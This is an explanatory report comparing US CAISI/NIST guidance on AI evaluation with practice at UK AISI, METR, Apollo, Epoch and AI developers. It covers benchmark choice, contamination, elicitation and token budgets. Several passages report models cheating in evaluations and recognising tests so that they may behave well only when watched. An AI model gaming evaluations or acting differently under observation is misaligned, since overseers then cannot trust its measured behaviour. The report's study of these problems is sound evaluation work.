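# How US government AI evaluation guidance compares with other evaluators' practice

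## The US guidance and the evaluators compared with it

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system tasks under set conditions, records what it does, and turns the record into a score. Most evaluations measure capability (how well the system can do something). Others measure propensity (how likely it is to behave in a certain way) or how well its safeguards resist people who try to break them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes the US government's voluntary guidance on running these tests. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its main guidance document, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks.

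### From a task to a score

Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model is accurate enough on chemistry questions to help its laboratory staff. It picks a benchmark of 200 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. A short program sends the model each question, with an instruction to end the reply with one letter. On the first question, the model writes two paragraphs of working and ends with C. The program finds the letter, compares it with the answer key and records a point if they match. If the model collects 150 points, its accuracy is 75%. The evaluation is automated in the sense that no person judges the individual answers. For questions with many acceptable answers, evaluators often have a second language model score each reply against a written rubric.

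Even this small procedure can go wrong in several ways. The model may pick the right answer but write "the third option", which the program marks as wrong. It may have seen the questions in training (evaluators call this contamination), so that the score partly reflects memory. Or every good model may score 95%, in which case the benchmark is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish between them. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine governments, including the US and the UK, adds that results from a prompt that works badly for a given model are little evidence of what that model could do with a better one. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can do is called elicitation, or, in CAISI's terminology, performance optimisation.

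It is harder to say what the 75% measures. Evaluators call the ability they want to measure the "construct", and a test has construct validity if it measures that ability. In NIST's example, a benchmark measures how accurately a model answers maths problems, and people then use the result to make claims about how well it reasons mathematically. The chemistry company has the same problem, because its staff need help with half-finished experiments and the benchmark consists of exam questions. A result has external validity if it holds in real use as well as under test conditions.

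Evaluation gets more complicated when the system under test is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. The model then needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a single final score leaves out much of what the agent did. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University describe using a language model to check what agents had done on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The most common violation, across all the models, was getting charges and refunds wrong. The accuracy scores would not have shown this, and the researchers could find it only because they had the transcripts, the full records of each model's inputs, outputs and tool calls.

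Developers evaluate their own models, and governments and third-party evaluators (organisations outside both groups) also run evaluations. Businesses about to deploy a model sometimes test it themselves. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman say evaluations are commonly used to track trends in what models can do and to inform decisions.

### CAISI, its three names and its remit

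CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute's old publications page, lists one draft, NIST AI 800-1, on how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

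The third name, CAISSI, follows from an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, under which federal agencies write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained about the word "artificial" at the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September, the day after the order. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In NIST's new titles, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence in general, not a system far beyond human ability, so "SI-driven uplift" in November 2026 means the same as "AI-driven uplift" would have in August.

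NIST's home page for CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the body's jobs. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems, including for backdoors and covert influence, and represents US interests abroad against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

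The measurement office that advises evaluators on comparing models fairly also has the task of helping to secure US "dominance" of international standards. Its technical advice should be judged on its merits, but that task gives other governments an obvious reason to be wary of adopting all of it.

CAISI's own testing follows the remit closely. The models named in NIST's 2026 announcements of CAISI's work are Chinese: DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April, and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In October 2026, Scale AI published the DualChem benchmark through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies assess a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI also evaluates American frontier models in partnership with their developers, and it drew on that experience when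 it wrote NIST AI 800-2.

### The documents and where they stand

Four CAISI documents directly address how to evaluate models. The earliest, Hamin and Edelman's write-up on agents that cheat in tests, ends with practices that NIST (2025) presents as preliminary, such as reviewing transcripts and closing loopholes in the tasks. NIST announced the next document, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *New Report* then introduced NIST AI 800-3, a technical report by CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on the statistics of benchmark scores. The newest is a draft on uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. NIST opened it for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

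| Document | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* | December 2025 | Research write-up, with preliminary practices |
| NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* | 30 January 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* | 19 February 2026 | Published report |
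| NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

(There are neighbours. Rao, Keller and colleagues, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, or NIST AI 800-4, deal with watching systems after release, and in autumn 2026 CAISI also put out practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.)

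The central document, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. No final version had been found by early December 2026, under its old number or a new one. NIST's running list of CAISI news doesn't include a final version, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft. Stronger evidence is that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the US, was still linking to the initial draft in July.

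NIST may well give 800-2 a new number, because it has started to move its AI reports into a new series. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems was NIST AI 100-2 in the edition labelled e2025, and became SP 2400-102 in the draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November. On that pattern, 800-2 would become SP 2400-802. That number is uncertain, though, because the same pattern would have turned the old misuse draft, 800-1, into SP 2400-801, and NIST gave that number to the uplift draft instead.

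### What NIST AI 800-2 contains

CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, whether they develop models, deploy them or test them for others. It also wrote for people who read evaluation reports and act on them, and it invited comments from business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators.

The advice comes as nine practices in three stages, with a glossary. The first stage is about deciding what to measure.

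- 1.1, define the evaluation objectives. The evaluator settles what the test is for before running it. An assessment of a high-stakes risk, for instance, may need the model's best or worst behaviour and have little use for the average.
- 1.2, select benchmarks that meet those objectives.

The second covers building the test and running it.

- 2.1, design the evaluation protocol, the full set of procedures for prompting, querying and scoring. CAISI discusses four principles here: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. Evaluators also document their settings, such as the number of trials for each question.
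- 2.2, write the evaluation code.
- 2.3, run the evaluation and track the results.
- 2.4, debug the evaluation, with some common bugs to look for.

The third is about what to make of the numbers.

- 3.1, analyse the results statistically and put a figure on the uncertainty. A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and a different set of questions might have produced a different score.
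- 3.2, share the details and data of the evaluation. Evaluators should consider reporting results question by question as well as in total.
- 3.3, report qualified claims, meaning claims that go no further than the results allow.

The chemistry company would go through all nine. It would write down that it wants help for laboratory staff (1.1) and perhaps notice that exam questions don't match that purpose well (1.2). It would set the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts (2.1), write and run the program (2.2 and 2.3), and find the problem with "the third option" (2.4). It would then give a margin of error (3.1), publish the prompt and the settings (3.2), and report that the model answers about three quarters of graduate chemistry questions correctly, without claiming that the model is a competent chemist (3.3).

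Within the nine, CAISI marks some of its advice as "emerging practice" to distinguish it from established practice. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives two examples, measuring worst-case behaviour (1.1) and releasing transcripts (3.2). CAISI was unsure where the line falls, since it asked commenters which practices are emerging and which already exist. An outsider trying to judge a dangerous capability would want to know how bad the worst case gets and to read the transcripts, but CAISI did not treat either practice as established.

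CAISI acknowledges other limits of the draft. The practices are preliminary as well as voluntary. They cover only automated benchmarks, which NIST says "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but recommends to organisations short of time, expertise or money. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation, and the uplift draft is one of these. The practices focus on capability, although CAISI notes that many also work for other properties, such as robustness.

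The Princeton researchers objected mainly to that last limit. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks may fail on the same 30% every time, so that its users can learn to keep it away from those tasks. Or it may fail on a different 30% in each run, so that nobody knows when to trust it. Ordinary accuracy is the same in both cases. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability. This may be a refinement for a company choosing a chatbot that its staff will supervise, but the researchers have a strong case when an agent issues refunds unattended.

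The draft NIST AI 800-2 has already shaped at least one other guide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 document for third-party evaluators on the draft, and the document follows much the same steps from objectives through to debugging. The Network left the interpretation of results out of scope, so its guide has no real counterpart to the third of CAISI's stages. The guide is not independent support for CAISI's approach, because CAISI hosted Network members in San Diego in December 2025 to work on best practices for automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) said afterwards that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the 800-2 draft.

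### The other evaluators

CAISI's nearest counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator of advanced AI. The two have run joint tests since they were called the US and UK AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI also publishes its own findings, some of which cast doubt on the reliability of test scores. It has begun checking whether models cheat in its evaluations, and in July 2026 it reported that every model it had checked tried to.

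METR is a third-party evaluator, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that specialises in agents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The International Network's guide leaves out agent evaluations and refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol.

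Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive, either by hiding what they are doing or by behaving differently when they seem to be under observation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Apollo found that frontier models can reliably tell transcripts of evaluations from those of real use. This ability, called test awareness, is a problem for every evaluator compared here, including CAISI, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

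Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. It runs many developers' models on the same benchmarks and publishes the scores, which are a useful check on the figures developers report for their own models.

The developers in the comparison are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. Each publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) with every major model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. A system card is a company's account of its own product, but it is often the only public record of tests that nobody outside the company could run. The division between developers and outside evaluators is not strict, because some cards include results from UK AISI or Apollo, which tested the model before its release at the developer's invitation.

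## Setting objectives and choosing benchmarks

CAISI's first two practices cover what an evaluator decides before testing begins. These decisions matter because even a flawlessly run test can miss a harm that nobody decided to look for. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tried out the draft guidance on language models that recommend houses to buyers, to see whether the models would steer people by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that the highest-stakes decisions came at the stage these two practices cover.

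### Stating the purpose and the construct

For practice 1.1, CAISI wants evaluators to specify how they will use the measurements and which construct they mean to measure, as Smith reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). The two are easy to confuse. The chemistry company from the earlier example has one use for the measurements, which is choosing a model for its laboratory staff. But the construct could be the ability to plan an experiment or to find the mistake in a colleague's half-finished procedure, and each ability needs a different test.

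The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on CAISI's draft and says more about the construct. It says the evaluator should define the construct operationally (roughly, precisely enough that a second person would build much the same test), state what falls outside it, and measure its component skills separately. For example, a question about the yield of a reaction takes both chemistry and arithmetic, and counting only final answers wouldn't show which of the two a model is bad at. The evaluator should also consider whether the aim is to predict a real outcome or to measure an abstract ability.

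*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging claims about AI systems, starts from a similar choice. The evaluator first decides whether a claim is about a criterion, which people can observe directly, or a construct, which they have to infer. The chemistry company's 75% is a claim about a criterion, so sound scoring is enough to support it. A claim that the model reasons well about chemistry is about a construct, so it also needs an argument connecting the exam questions to reasoning. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluators don't state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

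The purpose also determines which metric to report. The Network's example is a tool that sorts job applications. An employer who worries about overlooking strong candidates needs high recall, meaning the tool finds most of the good ones. An employer with too many applications may prefer high precision, meaning most of the people the tool picks are good. The same model can do well on one metric and badly on the other, so evaluators need to know what the employer wants the tool to do before they can usefully say how accurate it is.

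NFHA wants CAISI to go further and name discrimination as an objective in practice 1.1. Evaluators of systems in housing, lending and similar fields would then check whether a model treats identical requests differently by race or another protected characteristic (disparate treatment), and whether its outputs disadvantage one group more than others (disparate impact). CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, who may know little about fair housing law and so may not think of these checks themselves. This weakens the possible objection that the practice is general on purpose, and that anyone who states the purpose of a housing tool honestly will arrive at the checks anyway. NFHA also asks that legal and compliance teams help write the objectives, which seems easy and sensible.

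### Checking a candidate benchmark

Practice 1.2 covers finding a suitable benchmark. The Network suggests starting with a survey of public ones. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, includes many of them, which makes the survey quick but also makes it tempting to look no further. CAISI asks evaluators to document what each candidate actually measures and whether it matches the goal directly or is only a proxy. The Network also advises them to read the questions themselves where they can.

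The chemistry exam is a proxy, so the company needs some reason to believe that models with higher exam scores are more useful in the laboratory. It can ask its own chemists, and it can check how scores on different tests correlate. If the exam and a set of experiment-planning tasks both measure chemical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. If the exam scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a history exam, the chemistry exam probably measures something more general than chemistry and lacks discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

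A benchmark is of little help in choosing between models if every model fails it or if it is saturated. Scores are also hard to interpret on their own. A model that scores 10% looks hopeless until one learns that professional chemists score 12%. The Network therefore recommends baselines, such as the scores of human experts, and says these need to be statistically sound too. According to Keller and colleagues, many evaluations have no relevant baseline.

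The evaluator then looks at the quality of the questions. Varied questions are better, because a quirk that many of them share can distort the whole result. More questions are better too, because with only 200, the company shouldn't treat a gap of two or three points between models as meaningful. Contamination can also inflate a score. Suppose a model answers 150 of the 200 questions correctly, but 40 of those were in its training data and it answered them from memory. It then got only 110 of the other 160 right, so its accuracy on unseen chemistry is about 69%, not 75%. Training on questions in the same format can also raise a score, even if the model has never seen the questions themselves.

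NFHA raises a different worry under the heading of contamination, which CAISI covers in practice 1.2. A model may do well on existing fairness benchmarks because they leave out many of the ways it could discriminate. This is a problem of coverage rather than contamination, so keeping the questions secret wouldn't help. Fixing it requires new questions, such as whether the model sends families with the same budget to different neighbourhoods.

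The last consideration is how much computing and staff time a benchmark takes. The Network would also have evaluators check whether others have reported results on the same benchmark, since a very different score often points to a mistake. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* adds a requirement that benchmarks let evaluators repeat and reword each task to measure consistency, which would take more computing and staff time.

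Cost also affects what people choose to measure. CAISI says that automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers, and the Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate tend to end up measuring whatever a machine can score. It recommends comparing the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. NFHA's housing test shows the value of human review, because staff who read the raw data found invented facts and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. METR faces the same pressure when it chooses tasks for its time horizon. Unlike much valuable work, the new, harder tasks behind the figures in its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have checkable answers.

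### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of AI coding, had several of these problems. It consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then writes a change to the code. It gets the point if the changed code passes a set of automated tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software developers reviewed problems from an older collection and removed those that looked unclear or unfair.

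In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), the two reasons were that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Faulty questions and memorized answers make each other worse. For example, a test might pass only if the new function has a particular name, which the problem description never mentions. A capable model that fixes the bug under another name fails, while a model that remembers the project's real fix passes. Strong models can solve nearly all the fair problems, so the remaining differences in their scores may owe more to memory than to skill. Faulty questions also hide saturation. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and people will keep expecting improvement that isn't possible.

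Benchmarks now lose their usefulness quickly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. It was once a gold standard for professional knowledge, but the best models have now effectively solved it. According to the paper, a leaderboard score is valid only while the benchmark is neither saturated nor contaminated. Tests of dangerous knowledge have the same weakness, and *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines saturation in such tests. When every new model scores near the top of a test, a government can no longer use it to tell whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

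The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, on 27 October 2026. Its announcement, *FrontierCode 2.0*, defines success as a change that the project's maintainer would merge (accept into the code). This is a different construct from passing tests, as well as a new set of problems, because code can pass every test and still be too clumsy or hard to maintain for any maintainer to want it. Models also still have plenty of room to improve on the benchmark. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best score in its comparison.

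That figure comes from a developer that picked the benchmark for its own product announcement, so the ranking deserves less weight than the general level of the scores. Cognition has moved closer to measuring what software companies care about by asking whether a maintainer would merge the code, but the answer is a matter of judgement, so the score is harder to verify than one based on passing tests.

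### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One response to worn-out benchmarks is to average over many of them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends something like this because individual scores fluctuate, while rankings across broad groups of evaluations are more stable. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. A software company that relied on the overall index would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

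Even the separate scores come from benchmarks, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate real usefulness. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI systems could do rather than what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks.

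Epoch tried a more direct test, using tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch graded their work by the standard it applies to people. The test measures something close to what Epoch wants to know, which is whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

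In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Fable and Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. As researchers, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using models as graders.

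In October the top two models on the index were also the two best at Epoch's work, so the index did identify the leading group. But in November it couldn't separate two models within that group, and a manager who took their near-tie to mean that either would do equally well would have been wrong, at least at Epoch. These tasks came from one research organisation and were graded by hand against its own standard, and another employer's tasks might have favoured Astra.

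Hong and colleagues say Epoch's approach also takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and an evaluator with thirty models could hardly use it for each one. But the chemistry company has only a few candidates and a laboratory full of people who can recognize good work. It might well learn more from ten of last month's real tasks than from the 200 exam questions.

### Keeping the questions secret

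NIST addresses contamination more directly, by keeping the test data where nobody can train on it. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory that is separate from CAISI's evaluations. NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant: data providers, who submit an unpublished dataset with a task to perform on it, and model providers, who submit models. NIST runs the models on the same data with the same metrics and plans a public leaderboard that shows the uncertainty beside each score. It protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive but unclassified material.

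AITE is still small. It launched with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks. For now, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* cautions readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and CAISI asks other evaluators to show the same caution about external validity.

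DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, also relies on unseen questions. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated them and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are realistic and have both good and bad uses, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and told FedScoop that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching roughly 67%, so the benchmark is hard enough to be useful for a while. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as dual-use usually still answered it.

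Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how models handle dual-use questions and how much uplift a novice could get from them. Accuracy is at best a proxy for uplift. A correct answer may be useless to a novice who can't carry out the procedure, and it adds little if the novice could have found it in a textbook. Measuring uplift itself requires an uplift study of the kind that CAISI's November draft covers. The 67% describes chemistry answers, and officials should not read it as a level of danger.

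There are good arguments for keeping tests secret. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones, getting better at the test without getting better at what it measures. For AITE, NIST adds that some data shouldn't be public, which is surely true of some chemistry data.

But outsiders who can read the questions find mistakes. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. A wrong answer key could mark an agent's correct solution as a failure, making its justified confidence look like overconfidence. When the researchers kept only tasks without known errors, almost all agents scored better at predicting their own success. Such errors can survive careful preparation. Developers had screened SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI still found many bad tests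 in it two years later. With DualChem, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between 67% and 100% comes from the models' ignorance and how much from the answer key. Scale's business is building testing infrastructure, so it isn't a disinterested judge of its own questions.

CAISI has not settled how releasing a benchmark publicly affects later testing. Keller and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how to assess a benchmark's quality from public information. The Network recommends both inspecting a benchmark's questions and keeping them private, but evaluators can do both only if the benchmark's owner gives them access.

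Testing a model can also expose secret questions to its developer. Anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, so they stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them or train on them, and honors that agreement. NIST set up AITE's closed environment to reduce this risk, but it requires developers to submit their models to NIST, which some may not want to do.

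On balance, secrecy seems right for hazardous questions and for tests that a government plans to reuse, provided that someone independent can read them. Scale and CAISI could invite a few outside chemists to check the DualChem answer key under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish some harmless examples, and release more once the benchmark is no longer useful. These steps would preserve most of the protection that secrecy provides.

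An evaluator can also keep its test questions secret while publishing its methods. NIST publishes AITE's evaluation plan and promises to name the task and metric behind each result. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. Without these, outsiders can't assess whether the tests measure the right thing.

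### Where the choices part

Evaluators largely agree on the principles. CAISI and the Network's guide, which UK AISI presented in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), both have evaluators define the purpose and construct before choosing a benchmark. Epoch and NFHA work in the same order. But these organizations disagree about which purpose matters, and therefore about which tasks to include.

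Testing for national security risks is one of CAISI's jobs, and according to Fenkell, the government chose chemistry for DualChem. The research firm SemiAnalysis wants to track frontier models where they will have the most impact. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. They think selecting fields by their share of the economy, as some other designers do, is a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. NFHA, by contrast, puts housing first in its list of priorities for new benchmarks and warns that public agencies are already using models without adequate evaluation. Both choices are reasonable given each group's aims, but a city housing department that picked its model by GDPx would be relying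 on a test that excludes its kind of work.

The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. On Epoch's tasks, it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2. Both groups set out to test models on valuable professional work, so a buyer who knows only that about the tests can't tell which ranking to use.

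## Eliciting a model's full performance before scoring it

The chemistry company has chosen its 200 questions, but the score will still depend on how it asks them. If the prompt allows only a one-letter answer, a model that would normally work through the arithmetic has to guess, and it might score 60% when it is capable of 75%. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual remedies. An evaluator can prompt the model to break a problem into steps, give it tools such as a Python interpreter, have it write several answers and pick the best, put it in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise each other's work. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times as much computation to train the model.

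Many failures in untuned tests have little to do with the model's ability. In examples from METR's elicitation guidelines (2024), the software cuts off part of the task description, the model responds that it can't use the internet when it can, or it does half the job and suggests that someone else finish. METR calls these failures spurious because a bug fix or a little extra training would remove them on almost any set of tasks. If an evaluator counts them as inability, the score mostly reflects the quality of the setup.

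Tuning can also inflate a score. Suppose the company writes 20 equally good prompts, each giving the model a true accuracy of 60%. On 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the best would be about 69%, and a company that reported it would overstate the model's accuracy by about 9 points. Scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the real overstatement would be smaller. The company might also add hints that help only with these particular questions. In both cases it has overfitted, and the model will do worse on new questions than the score suggests.

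### Performance optimisation and the aims it competes with

In practice 2.1 of NIST AI 800-2, CAISI lists performance optimisation, its term for elicitation, alongside comparability, external validity and cost control. An evaluator can rarely satisfy all four. Suppose the company is comparing two models, and one does best with a long prompt full of worked examples while the other does best with a single line. For comparability, the company would give both models the same prompt, but to optimise performance it would give each model the prompt that suits it. For external validity, it would use whatever the chemists will actually type, which is probably a hurried half-sentence. Each further prompt the company tries also means paying for another round of answers.

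The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves part of this conflict by separating how answers are scored from how they are produced. Evaluators should always score answers with the same rubrics and graders, but how strictly they standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. A company that wants to know which model performs better with its existing prompt should hold the prompt constant, whereas one that wants to know what each model can do should adapt the prompt to each. The Network thinks elicitation also matters in tests of typical performance, because evaluators still have to make sure that the model behaves in the test as it would in practice.

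A test with the tuned prompt can also have greater external validity than one with the naive prompt, for example if the company plans to build the tuned prompt into its own laboratory software.

The Network is less helpful on cost. It says it is an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing count as good practice, so a small third-party evaluator that can't afford everything on the list gets little advice on what to drop.

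### Keeping some questions untouched

UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and it wrote its protocol, a checklist, so that its teams would at least do the science in the same way. Researchers start from a baseline to see what each change adds. They choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against data leakage, in which information from the test questions gets into the tuning. They report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't retry what failed. The checklist also covers the craft, such as how to write prompts and find and fix egregious failures.

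The Network's guide credits this protocol for its advice on dividing up a benchmark. The evaluator sorts the questions into three sets, with no question in more than one:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 questions, for reading closely and experimenting by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and other settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, for the final score only.

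If the chemistry company had 100 questions, it might put 3 in the exploratory set, 72 in the tuning set and 25 in the evaluation set. It could notice from the first 3 that the model writes "the third option" where the program expects a letter. It would compare prompts on the 72, choose one and finalize every setting before looking at the 25. According to the Network, tuning on the same data that produces the reported score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

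Avoiding the mistake makes the score less precise, because the evaluation set has only 25 of the 100 questions. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of its score (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 25, or about 10 percentage points, compared with about 5 on all 100 questions. A score of 60% on the evaluation set would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so although the company has stopped overfitting, it can hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one.

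Using three quarters of the questions for tuning helps because a small tuning set makes it easy to pick a prompt that scored well by luck. Even with 72 questions, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the company would struggle to recognise a prompt that was 3 points better than the rest.

The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. With 2,000 questions, a 75% share would put 1,500 in the tuning set, probably far more than an evaluator needs to choose a prompt. An evaluator could instead tune on 200 and keep the other 1,800 for a final score with a standard error of just over 1 percentage point.

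This caveat helps only evaluators with plenty of questions. A company with 100 questions might do better to tune on similar ones from elsewhere and save the whole benchmark for the final score. METR's guidelines take this approach, using a separate "dev suite" of tasks for tuning. But settings that suit the other questions may not suit the benchmark.

### What a token budget does to a capability claim

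Evaluators usually cap the tokens (the words or word fragments a model reads and writes), steps, time or money that a model may use on each attempt. These caps used to matter little because most models got stuck long before reaching them. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that this was no longer true of cyber tasks. Inference scaling is the improvement that comes from letting a finished model compute for longer on each task.

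UK AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that compressed the earlier history of an attempt so that the model could continue when the full record was too long for it to read at once.

The recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. UK AISI says that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5 points or so would take another 50 million tokens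 per attempt.

Even with budgets of this size, UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A low score at 2 million tokens is therefore poor evidence about what an attacker with a few dollars to spend could do. Evaluators spend more because they run many attempts. A suite of 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost about $3,500 per model at the average price. To find a sensible stopping point, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

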